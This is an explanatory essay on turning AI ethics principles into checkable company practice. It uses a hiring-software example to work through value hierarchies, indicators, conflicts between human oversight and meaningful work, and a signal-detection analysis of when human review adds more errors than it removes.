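# Turning AI Ethics Principles into Company Practice: Human Oversight and Meaningful Work

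## What are AI ethics principles, and why do they not tell a company what to do?

An AI ethics principle is a short, general statement of what artificial intelligence should respect or promote, such as fairness, privacy or human autonomy. Governments, companies, professional associations and universities have written many of them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published such statements, and *Responsible AI* (2026) reports over 160 sets of principles.

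The statements overlap a good deal. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center read 36 sets of principles and found eight shared themes. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists them as human control of technology, privacy, fairness and non-discrimination, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Another review, by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, found agreement around five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But according to *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), they also found that the documents differ on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to implement them. Human control is missing from the list of five, and neither list mentions work.

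The European version matters most here, because the EU later legislated on some of the same subjects. In June 2018 the EU's executive set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, recounts that it had two documents to write, the first of them a set of ethics guidelines. A draft in December 2018 drew more than 500 comments, and the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), followed in April. It starts from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people should be able to find out how a system works and why it produced a given result). From these the group derived seven requirements:

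- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

In July 2020, after a pilot with outside organisations, the group added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI. The checklist is a real step towards practice, but the company that fills it in also judges the answers.

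### Oversight, meaningful work and the vocabulary of checking

Human oversight is the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can step in to prevent or reduce harm. It usually takes one of three forms. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. With human-in-the-loop oversight, a recruiter approves or rejects each recommendation before it affects anyone. With human-on-the-loop oversight, the software sorts applicants by itself while a recruiter watches and intervenes when something looks wrong. With human-in-command oversight, managers set the software's goals, review its results every few months and keep the power to stop using it. The European Commission's page on the guidelines lists all three as ways to achieve oversight, so an employer could pick the cheapest and still claim to have followed the principle.

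Meaningful work is worth doing and feels worth doing to the person who does it. It usually comes from purpose, skill, autonomy and relationships with other people.

In EU law, the *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name; the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. Here the software firm is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the recruiter who watches the system is the *overseer*. A *control* is a procedure for preventing or detecting one specific failure. For instance, the software might hold back every rejection letter until a recruiter has opened the application. An *audit* is a systematic check of evidence against stated criteria by someone who did not do the work. An auditor could test the control on rejection letters by picking fifty letters at random and comparing when each was sent with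 when the application was opened. The auditor could not test "respect for human autonomy" in a similar way until somebody had decided what it requires of this employer and this software.

### Why principles work better in medicine

Since the 1970s, medical ethics has relied on four principles (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice), an approach called principlism. Statements of AI ethics have converged on a very similar set. Mittelstadt argues that this similarity should not reassure us, because medicine has four things to support its principles that AI development lacks.

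One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctor and patient share an aim. Both want the patient to get better, and the doctor has a fiduciary duty, meaning a formal obligation to put the patient's interests first. A private AI developer's main duty is to its shareholders, and the people its system ranks or scores are often not even its customers. Deciding what fairness requires then becomes a contest between parties who want different things. Hospitals and drug companies also need money, but Mittelstadt argues that they pursue it under strict regulation that protects patients.

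Medicine also has a long professional history, in which duties became more specific after serious abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. The codes of the main computing associations, the IEEE and the ACM, are short and theoretical by comparison.

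For a company, the most important part of the argument is the lack of proven methods for translating principles into practice. A principle has to be translated into a mid-level norm, and the norm into a low-level requirement. In the hiring example, "respect human autonomy" might become "a person can reverse any automated rejection", and then "a recruiter can reinstate an applicant within two working days without a manager's approval". Neither step follows by logic alone, so someone has to choose in light of the technology and the setting, and another employer could choose differently from the same principle. The two-day rule therefore needs its own justification, even if the principle is widely accepted. Mittelstadt adds that fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", which reasonable people interpret in conflicting ways. Everyone may be able to sign a statement because it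 is vague. Hospitals deal with this through ethics committees, precedents and house policies, and clinicians rarely reason directly from the four principles.

The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose their licence and be sued by the patient, whereas a software engineer expelled from the ACM can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which codes of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

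### What has changed since 2019

Legal accountability has changed the most. The EU's AI Act now places duties on providers and deployers, including human oversight, and enforces them with fines. Professional accountability has barely changed. The Act regulates products and organisations, and developers of high-risk systems still don't need the kind of licence Mittelstadt proposed.

The number of methods for putting AI ethics principles into practice has grown, but that doesn't mean the methods have been proven. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) lists an overabundance of tools as one of five explanations for the gap between principle and practice. In a careful recent example, *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) offer trainees a portfolio of technical and organisational measures, sorted by the ALTAI requirements.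 The portfolio grew out of work with academic and industrial partners on six European use cases. In early pilots, participants had trouble even matching an ethical issue to the requirement it came under. Prégent and Grinbaum present the measures as options to adapt and do not claim that they are the correct ones.

Professional norms have advanced only slightly. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes a survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries. They widely recognised transparency, accountability and privacy as core principles, but few of the practitioners had any formal education in ethics.

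Private developers still lack, as they did in 2019, a common aim comparable to medicine's care for the patient, but there is now some reason to think that Mittelstadt's argument put too much weight on this point. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone shares a moral purpose. One interviewee, whose organisation ran a chatbot for possible victims, saw traceability as a danger. The chatbot had no user accounts, collected no IP addresses and included a quick-exit button. Another interviewee, who worked on dark-web investigations, considered protecting data at all costs "a hindrance to the cause" and wanted to link as much of it as possible. Both meant to protect victims. The interviews show that people who share an aim can still disagree about what a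 principle requires. They cannot show how common such disagreements are, and they record what people said about their systems, not how the systems behaved. Medicine may benefit less from its common aim than from the committees, boards and courts that decide what the aim requires.

### Three gaps under one name

The "principles-to-practice gap" that researchers often describe as a single problem is at least three different failures, and a remedy for one can do nothing to fix another.

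A company may not know what a principle requires. Prégent and Grinbaum point out that an engineer who knows that human oversight matters still does not know what form it should take, who should carry it out or at which stage. According to *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), software engineers generally know the principles but still struggle to apply them, partly because principles conflict and no rule determines which takes precedence. One of the 21 scientists and engineers whom Sanderson and colleagues interviewed at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, raised the case of a drone that does not respond when its remote pilot uses the switch to disable it, perhaps because the communications link has failed. The Australian principle under discussion, that organisations should enable human oversight, does not settle whether giving the pilot a switch was enough, or who is responsible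 if the drone crashes.

A company may know what it should do but lack the motivation to do it. An interviewee who sold business software told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that most companies did not care about worker exploitation in their supply chains until investors pressed them, and that "we still need to drive revenue first". This kind of motivation belongs more to the organisation than to its staff. Another interviewee, who was building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea, was already convinced that the work required long contact with the people who would use the tool or be affected by it. The fellowship that paid for the project provided no resources, connections or mandate for that contact, and the developer eventually became discouraged.

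A company may also do the right thing and be unable to show it. Sanderson and colleagues found that projects often expressed principles about human and environmental wellbeing as indirect aims, with no requirement that anyone could verify. One scientist felt good about forecasting grass yields because the work would help the environment, which may be true. Another interviewee wanted a log that nobody could alter, since people may be tempted to tamper with the record after something goes wrong. Without these records, an outsider cannot tell a diligent company from one that has only published a statement. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) cites several scholars who warn that such statements can replace real accountability.

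Do-Ngoc and Carmel also reject the idea of a single gap, and they draw finer distinctions. In their interviews, they found some concerns that had never occurred to anyone. With others, people put competing aims first, lacked the resources or authority to act, or left the matter to someone else, as when one developer held that ethics was the responsibility of whoever applied the technology. Some concerns were also narrowed when people built them into the system. The dark-web investigator had turned responsible AI into the routine "label it, audit it, validate it", with spot checks for bias and audits of where data came from. These safeguards are useful for testing whether the output is reliable, but they don't address whether anyone should have collected the data at all. Any company that tries to make its ethics auditable risks narrowing a principle in the same way, to fit the evidence it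 has available.

How the employer with the ranking software should spend its money depends on which problem it has. Training helps a recruiter who does not know when to overrule the software, but it does little if the recruiter's bonus depends on applications processed per hour. Without logs, an auditor will learn nothing about either problem.

### Why these two principles make a good test

The Expert Group's principle of respect for human autonomy covers both human oversight of AI in work processes and AI that aims to create meaningful work. Guillén, Fischer and colleagues (2023) also discuss both under autonomy when they apply the four principles to factories in *Ethical Compliance of AI Tools in Industrial Manufacturing*. They list the loss of skill and of meaning in work as threats to workers' dignity. They also want overseers to have competence, authority and training about automation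 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Since then, the two have developed differently. Laws and draft standards now cover human oversight, so a company has an outside reason to act and a text to consult, though it may still not know whether its overseers catch anything. Meaningful work has questionnaires and decades of research behind it, so a company could measure it soon, but almost no rules require it to. If a way of turning principles into practice works for both, it probably does not depend on having a helpful law or a ready-made scale.

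The two principles can also conflict. Prégent and Grinbaum warn that a measure that serves one requirement may undermine another, as when audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. In the hiring case, an employer that makes a recruiter approve every recommendation has strengthened oversight, at least on paper, but may also have reduced the recruiter's job from judging people to clicking through a queue. If it logs every click to prove that the reviews took place, it is also monitoring its staff, and Guillén and colleagues count workplace surveillance among the threats to workers' freedom and autonomy. If it instead lightens the work by sending the recruiter only a handful of cases, nobody will review the rest. Sanderson and colleagues found that project teams facing such conflicts often favoured one principle over the others without bringing the people concerned together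 to weigh them. This is easy to do when the compliance department handles oversight and human resources handles job quality.

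## How can a principle be turned into something a company can check?

Methods for making a principle checkable add steps between the principle and the evidence, so that people can argue about one choice at a time. For example, a recruiter and a manager may agree that people should oversee the software that ranks applications but disagree about how many applications one person can properly read in a day. Knowing where they disagree will help them make progress.

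### From values to requirements and indicators

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed a tool called the values hierarchy in 2013. It has much the same three levels as the translation that Mittelstadt described: a value such as privacy, norms for a particular setting, and design requirements that an engineer can build. Van de Poel (2024) explains in *Design for values* that someone has to settle what the value means in general (conceptualisation) before translating it into norms and requirements for one product (specification).

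Privacy can mean secrecy, control over who gets one's data, or keeping data within the setting where people shared it, so that an employer does not learn what a patient told a doctor. For a health app, secrecy requires collecting little data and deleting it early. Control requires an interface where users choose what to share and can change their minds later. Keeping data in its setting requires designers to work out in advance who may pass what data to whom. An engineer who goes straight from "privacy" to "encrypt the database" has chosen one of these meanings without noticing.

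A company can also use the hierarchy from the bottom up, by taking an existing rule and asking what it is for. If recruiters must click "confirm" on every ranking and the only reason anyone can give is that the software came with a confirm button, the rule does not serve any value.

A norm has to be a fitting response to the value, and the requirements together have to be enough to satisfy the norm. Both conditions can fail when a company borrows someone else's hierarchy. *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from the EU farming technology project IoF2020, starts with the value of autonomy. It derives the norm that a system should not steer its users' decisions, and then the requirement to show users every option with its pros and cons. That norm is reasonable for a farmer's planning tool, but it would rule out ranking software, which is meant to steer recruiters towards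 some applicants.

Companies often do only part of what a principle demands, whereas design requirements are usually either met or not. The VCIO model (values, criteria, indicators and observables) in the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) allows for partial compliance by using graded answers to each question. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, illustrate it with transparency. One criterion for transparency is documentation of how the system operates. The indicator is the question of whether the system's characteristics are documented, and the observables are the possible answers, graded in seven levels. For the hiring software, the answers to "Can a recruiter reverse a ranking?" might run from "no", through "with a manager's approval", to "yes, alone and before the applicant hears anything".

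The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted to print the results on a label like the one for energy efficiency, with a grade for each of six values. HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, says the scale runs from A to G. The six values are transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability, so neither human oversight nor meaningful work would get its own grade. The label also doesn't show which grade is good enough for a particular use. To help with that, the group proposed classifying uses separately, by how severe the harm could be and how much the people affected depend on the decision. The classes run from 0, where ethics needs no special attention, to 4, where nobody should use an automated system. The group left regulators and users to judge what is acceptable, so a firm whose software gets a C for accountability still has to decide whether a C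 is good enough for hiring.

Martin and colleagues add a level for principles between values and criteria. They reason that a value describes a desirable state, while a principle is an instruction to act. They tried the extended model on a robot that looks for radiological hazards and on a face-swapping system, and they argue that the indicators must be adapted to each use.

### Who does the translating, and what they find

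IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the process around these steps. A team first describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then identifies the values at stake, ranks them, and turns them into requirements. The team treats threats to those values as design risks, which it works to reduce and tests for. Throughout, it records the values and keeps stakeholders informed.

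To gather values, the team looks at the system through several ethical theories. For the ranking software, asking about consequences would bring up the qualified people it wrongly rejects. Asking about duties might lead the team to consider whether the firm owes a rejected applicant a reason. Virtue ethics, which is concerned with character, leads the team to ask how years of approving rankings would affect a recruiter's judgement, a concern most lists of AI principles would never have raised. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) supports using several theories because each encourages a different perspective on the same technology.

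The standard prescribes a process and leaves the thresholds to the team, so two firms could follow it and build very different systems. The AI Ethics Impact Group warned that checking only the process may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large vendors with well-staffed compliance departments. It recommended checking the system as well.

AIOLIA, an EU research project, has tried this kind of translation on real systems. Its six European use cases lie behind the training portfolio of Prégent and Grinbaum. Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, set out a pathway of four steps: choose the principles that matter for the system, divide each into components, devise practical measures for every component, and validate the result with the people who will use it. For each measure, the company answers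 nine questions:

- What exactly is the measure?
- Why is it relevant?
- How can the company achieve it?
- How can someone assess whether the company has done so?
- What might get in the way?
- What are the risks of failing?
- What are the benefits of succeeding?
- Who is responsible for carrying it out and monitoring it?
- Which laws, standards or other obligations apply?

The pathway is a simplified version of one that academic and industrial partners followed in 2025. Their cases were medical imaging, safety analysis for cars, rating employees' vulnerability to phishing, detecting harmful content, virtual assistants, and deepfake therapy for grief and trauma. They arrived at 12 principles, 37 components and 175 measures. The phishing case was originally about recruiters using AI in hiring, but changed during the project.

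The partners kept classifying and defining the same principles in different ways. The car-safety engineers treated human oversight as a principle in its own right. The doctors' group treated it as part of accountability, the virtual-assistant group as part of safety, and the phishing group as part of avoiding over-reliance on AI. The virtual-assistant group used "safety" to mean the safety of users, whereas in the EU's ALTAI checklist it mainly means the safety of the system. Bayerl and colleagues conclude that "a tidy principle-based framework is an illusion".

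This overlap is a problem when comparing companies by their grades, as the VCIO label would. A good grade for accountability may cover human oversight at a hospital but not at a car supplier. The overlap is less of a problem within one company, because the same log can serve several principles if somebody has written down what each principle means there. Bayerl and colleagues also say they cannot establish whether the measures are sufficient or effective.

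Many translations are much less specific than the nine questions. For factories, Guillén and colleagues derive the need for oversight from autonomy, and the need for suitable interfaces and training from oversight. They also recommend impact assessments. To protect meaningful work, they suggest training operators before the tools come into use, asking them about the effects, and dealing with any re-skilling problems. A factory manager could agree with all of this and still not know how long the training should last, who should give it, or how to tell whether an operator can now spot a wrong output. They say accuracy should be "particularly high" when a system directly affects people, but they give no figure. Guillén and colleagues call their paper "a first attempt", and a single figure for all factories would probably be useless anyway, but the manager still has to work out these details.

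### A worked example

Suppose a firm with four recruiters uses AI to rank job applicants and wants to respect both human oversight and meaningful work. It might arrive at the following.

| Step | Human oversight | Meaningful work for recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The firm rejects nobody until a recruiter has judged the application on its merits. | Recruiters keep a job in which they judge people. |
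| Requirement | The software holds each rejection until a recruiter has read the application and entered a reason. The recruiter can reverse the software without a manager's approval. | Every recruiter fills some posts from start to finish, from the advert to the offer. |
| Owner | Head of recruitment | Head of recruitment |
| Indicator | Share of planted errors that recruiters catch. The firm invents suitable applicants and makes the software rank them low. | Share of each recruiter's hours spent on posts they fill from start to finish |
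| Threshold | At least 36 of 40 each quarter | At least one third, for every recruiter |
| Record | Each decision with its time, reason and recruiter; results of the planted tests | Work schedules; notes of a quarterly meeting with recruiters and of what changed afterwards |

A value judgement enters at every step, including the ones that look like administration.

The oversight norm protects people whom the software ranks too low but does not address those it ranks too high, because the firm has decided that wrongly rejecting someone is worse than wasting an hour on an interview. Gradient Institute's *Three habits to cultivate when converting ethical AI principles* suggests asking what is the worst that can happen to the most adversely affected person, which would lead to the same choice. The norm for meaningful work puts skill and judgement ahead of purpose, autonomy and relationships,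 though some recruiters might have put relationships with colleagues first.

The requirement translates "on its merits" into reading the application and giving a reason. Letting recruiters overrule the software on their own favours their individual judgement over consistency between them. For meaningful work, the firm has assumed that doing a whole task makes recruiting worthwhile, which is plausible, but the firm should check this with the recruiters.

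*Owner.* The owner needs the power to hire staff or slow down recruitment, otherwise naming them in the table has no effect. Giving both requirements the same owner makes one person responsible for any conflict between them, but an expensive solution will also come out of that person's budget.

For this indicator, whoever invents the planted applicants decides what "suitable" means. If the invented applicants all have conventional careers, the test will not show whether recruiters rescue good applicants with unusual careers. The firm is also deceiving its staff a little, though it could tell them that tests take place without saying which applications are invented.

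*Threshold.* With only 40 tests, luck affects whether a team passes. If the tests are independent, a team that catches 80% of errors in the long run will pass in about one of every thirteen quarters, and a team that catches 90% will fail more than a third of the time. Lowering the pass mark protects good recruiters from false alarms but leaves applicants less protected from weak oversight. The firm can calculate how often each mistake will happen, but not which is worse. The one-third threshold for meaningful work has an even weaker basis. It applies to each recruiter individually because an average would let the firm give one person all the interesting work.

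*Record.* The log also monitors the recruiters, so the firm has to decide who may see it and whether it can affect anyone's pay.

### How an indicator loses the principle

One measure that Bayerl and colleagues list for checking human review is the percentage of reports that humans have validated. The engineers in AIOLIA's car-safety case could have scored 100% on this measure while missing serious errors. They were reviewing hazard analyses drafted by an AI tool, and up to 45% of its suggestions were correct but useless. Under time pressure, the engineers began to approve entries in batches, and they missed all the high-priority errors planted in the material. One contradiction that experts missed had the car in reverse gear while parking forwards.

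These engineers were finishing their work, which is what the indicator counted, so they were not necessarily cheating. Economists call the wider problem Goodhart's law: once people are judged by a measure, they adapt to it, and it stops tracking what it used to.

Remedies can go wrong in the same way. The guidelines sensibly recommend removing the option to approve in bulk, but they also recommend requiring a written justification for any rating other than "Correct and Useful". That rule makes agreement the quickest answer for a tired engineer. It would be better to require a reason for approvals too, or at least for a random sample of them.

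The imaginary firm's indicators can also fail. Recruiters may learn to recognise the invented applicants. They could also pass the test by reversing every rejection they even slightly doubt, which would reinstate all the planted applicants but also send many unsuitable ones to interview. The head of recruitment, who is responsible for the requirement, could plant errors too obvious to miss. A manager can also increase the recorded hours spent filling posts from start to finish just by relabelling tasks.

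The usual reply is to use several indicators that are hard to game all at once. The firm could have a second recruiter re-read a random sample of real decisions without seeing the first recruiter's answers. A recruiter who reverses everything would then do well on the planted errors but badly on the sample. Someone other than the owner could write the planted applications. The firm could also use an anonymous questionnaire about the job alongside the count of hours, and should investigate if the hours rise while the answers get worse.

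This reply is good up to a point. Every extra indicator takes time and usually means more monitoring of the recruiters, and a manager who wants a good result can still choose all the indicators to get one. More detail also makes a scheme harder to reuse, so Gradient Institute advises being specific, "but no more than necessary". The firm could fairly easily reuse its norms in another department, but not its figure of 36 out of 40.

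### When the two requirements collide

Suppose the software recommends rejecting 1,000 applications a week and each takes six minutes to read properly, for a total of 100 hours. The four recruiters work a combined 140 hours a week, and a third of this, almost 47 hours, is reserved for filling posts from start to finish. That leaves about 93 hours for reading, even if they do nothing else, so the firm is about seven hours short and cannot meet both requirements.

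Van de Poel describes four ways of dealing with conflicts between values. One is to put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, as in cost-benefit analysis. The firm would then need to set a price for a wrongly rejected applicant and another for an hour of dull work, and most of the disagreement would be about those two prices. Another is to set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. The firm has already set its minimums, but no arrangement of its four recruiters meets them all, so it must hire someone or lower a minimum.

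The firm could also specify one of the values differently. If recruiters review the rejections for the posts they are filling, the same hours count towards both requirements. This might be a real improvement, since reading applications is part of filling a post and the recruiter would know what the post needs. But recruiters might also be doing the same review work as before, with only its description changed. The firm could find out by asking them whether their week had changed.

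The remaining option is a new design that removes the conflict. Van de Poel's example, according to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, is the Oosterschelde storm barrier in the Netherlands. The original plan was a closed dam, which would have protected the land behind it but destroyed a saltwater ecosystem. Engineers instead built a barrier that closes only in severe weather. The firm could have the software show recruiters the parts of an application that bear on each criterion for the post. If this cut the reading time to five minutes per application, the recruiters would need only 83 hours and could meet both requirements. But the software would then choose what recruiters look at, which would weaken the oversight that the reading was meant to provide.

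### Who gets to choose

Someone with the authority to decide has to choose between these solutions. Bayerl and colleagues report that people tend to prefer the measures they know, with data scientists favouring technical solutions and lawyers favouring governance. In AIOLIA, the industrial partners generally wrote the first list of measures. They knew the systems best but also had the most to lose from an expensive requirement.

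The people affected should therefore take part in the review. Value sensitive design, an older approach that van de Poel draws on, distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Recruiters are direct stakeholders of the ranking software and are easy to find. Rejected applicants are indirect stakeholders and are harder to involve, but the firm could invite some of them to take part or ask an organisation that represents jobseekers.

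Participants need not agree on their reasons. Recruiters may want to read every application because it keeps their skills alive, applicants because they want a hearing, and the legal department because it fears a lawsuit. Van de Poel calls this an "overlapping consensus," a term from the political philosopher John Rawls. He also warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful and be morally unacceptable. Consultation does not remove this danger, because in most firms management can listen and then do as it likes unless a law or collective agreement prevents it.

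Recording the reasons makes that harder to do quietly. Bayerl and colleagues advise companies to document disagreements as well as decisions. The firm might record that it hired a part-time recruiter to cover the missing seven hours, that the finance department objected to the cost, that the recruiters had asked for half their hours instead of a third, and that the head of recruitment will reconsider the figure in six months. A recruiter who still thinks a third is too little then knows which argument to answer and whom to approach.

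## What must be true for a person to oversee an AI system effectively?

The imaginary employer makes a recruiter read every application that its software would reject, and lets the recruiter overrule the software without asking a manager. This protects applicants only if the recruiter can tell a bad rejection from a good one and is in a position to act on that judgment. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and conclude that an effective overseer must have power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

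### Four conditions for the overseer

Power means being able to change what the system does or what follows from it. A factory robot may need a stop button. When software advises a university admissions committee, the committee may only need to be able to disregard the advice. An overseer lacks power if the stop button is broken, or if they have only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", which look like ways to intervene but make no real difference. For example, a recruiter who clicks "reinstate" has a pseudo-option if the rejection email has already gone out.

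The overseer also has to know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. This includes knowing what the system is doing, how to intervene and what would happen next, though the knowledge need not be perfect. A recruiter who sees a score of 41 out of 100 but not the application behind it does not know enough. Even a recruiter who sees both may judge the application poorly, because seeing the score first tends to anchor their judgement and draw their attention to whatever agrees with it. Hiding the score until the recruiter has formed a view may help.

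Self-control means being able to decide on an action and then carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars all day while nothing happens will eventually stop paying attention, however conscientious they are. A recruiter reading their 150th application on a Friday afternoon will too. A fast reaction can still count as self-controlled, as when a worker presses the stop button just before a robot hits someone.

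Finally, the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees admissions software could use overrides to push down applicants of colour. A more ordinary problem is a conflict of roles, such as when the manager who should correct unfair rankings also has the job of inviting only the top candidates. Paperwork required only for overrides, like the written justifications recommended after the car-safety case, can also weaken an overseer's motivation to reduce the risk.

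Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so an employer that withholds power or knowledge from its overseers cannot fairly blame them for what goes wrong. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical lender whose employee reviews about 300 proposals a day from an AI system, some of them to freeze a customer's account. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each. They use M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had the authority or information to prevent it.

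Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and power, but they leave open the large question of how much is enough in any given place. They keep the word "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a hospital and a warehouse need different amounts.

### The organisation around the overseer

Even a well-equipped overseer may be unable to deal with a problem that starts elsewhere. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats oversight as something an organisation arranges. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, which brought together researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law. The paper defines oversight as people monitoring a system and being able to intervene, based on professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law, to sufficiently reduce the risks of a specific use. Overseers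 are effective to the extent that they reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls human involvement "effective" only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so under either definition, appointing an overseer is not enough to show that oversight is effective.

The framework treats oversight as a separate job from the task, with its own goals, staff, software and hours. In a hospital, the task might be to find bleeding in a brain scan. An AI tool marks suspicious regions and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. For oversight, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's accuracy. One person can have both jobs, as the employer's recruiters do when they use the ranking software to fill a post and also check its rejections. The employer then has to budget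 time for both, and a recruiter who is behind on filling posts will be tempted to take time from checking.

Oversight itself usually needs at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A recruiter reverses one rejection.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the system or the way people work with it. A developer notices that the software marks down people returning from parental leave, and retrains it.
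- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer orders the retraining, or suspends the software until it is done.

People at different layers of oversight have to communicate. If the recruiter cannot report the pattern to the developer, the recruiter will have to rescue the same kind of applicant every week and will miss some. Adding overseers does not automatically help. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

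They also distinguish three increasingly demanding grades of success. In a *handover*, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits, for example when the ranking software cannot read a scanned application. In *error detection*, the person notices a wrong output without any alarm from the system and decides whether to override it. In *synergy*, the highest grade, people override the wrong outputs and keep the right ones, so they and the AI do better together than either would alone. A reviewer can catch many errors and still make the overall results worse by overriding correct outputs, yet many companies that put a person in charge of checking seem to assume they will get synergy.

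### When review adds more errors than it removes

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, explain how this can happen using signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence. The theory separates sensitivity from response bias, which people easily confuse. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a wrong output from a right one. Response bias is how readily they call an output wrong, given the same evidence. For example, a smoke alarm that can distinguish smoke from steam is more sensitive than one that can't. An alarm that goes off at the faintest trace of either has a different bias, so it will catch more fires but also give more false alarms.

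Response bias can shift without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of words contained a given theme. Those who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say yes, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. An employer that tracked only its recruiters' accuracy could miss this kind of shift.

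For yes-or-no decisions, the effect of review comes down to three numbers. Let *p* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *H* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *F* the share of right outputs that the reviewer mistakenly reverses. Reversing a wrong yes-or-no answer makes it right, so review removes *pH* errors per output. It also adds (1 − *p*)*F* new ones. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

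*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Suppose the ranking software recommends 1,000 rejections and 40 of them are wrong. The recruiter catches half of the 40 errors but wrongly reverses 3% of the 960 correct recommendations. That removes 20 errors and adds about 29, so the total rises from 40 to about 49. The recruiter accepted 97% of the correct recommendations but still made the overall results worse, because there were far more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

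The result depends heavily on the details. The table gives averages per 1,000 outputs.

| Situation | Errors before review | Errors caught | Right outputs reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recruiter above | 40 | 20 | 28.8 | 48.8 |
| Same sensitivity, slower to reverse | 40 | 13.1 | 9.6 | 36.5 |
| Same sensitivity, quicker to reverse | 40 | 29 | 96 | 107 |
| Catches 80%, still reverses 3% of right outputs | 40 | 32 | 28.8 | 36.8 |
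| Same recruiter, AI wrong 10% of the time | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| Same recruiter, AI wrong 1% of the time | 10 | 5 | 29.7 | 34.7 |
| A second recruiter must agree to each reversal | 40 | 10 | 0.9 | 30.9 |

The formula for sensitivity is *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), where *Z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. The recruiter's *d′* is about 1.9 in all three cases. Telling this recruiter to "be more vigilant" could easily produce the row with 107 errors, since the recruiter would reverse more of the AI's correct decisions as well as more of its wrong ones. Training that improves sensitivity would help, as would showing the recruiter better information.

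With these values of *H* and *F*, the same recruiter is useful when the AI is wrong 10% of the time but harmful when it is wrong 1% of the time. The break-even error rate is about 5.7%. In practice the values would probably change as the AI improved, because the reviewer would become less likely to catch the remaining errors. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, since it is then rational for the reviewer to attend to other things.

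Requiring a second opinion before any reversal does surprisingly well in the table, and it adds little work because the second recruiter rereads only the 49 or so cases that the first wanted to reverse. But the calculation assumes that the two recruiters make mistakes independently, and the benefit shrinks if the same application misleads both.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* gives the example of an AI system that checks pills before a pharmacy dispenses them. A false alarm causes a minor disruption, while a missed error could give a patient the wrong medicine, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms. The employer similarly decided that wrongly rejecting someone is worse than wasting an hour on an interview. Its recruiter rescued 20 suitable applicants but added 29 unnecessary interviews.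 If a wrongful rejection is more than about one and a half times as bad as an unnecessary interview, the review was worthwhile even though it increased the number of errors.

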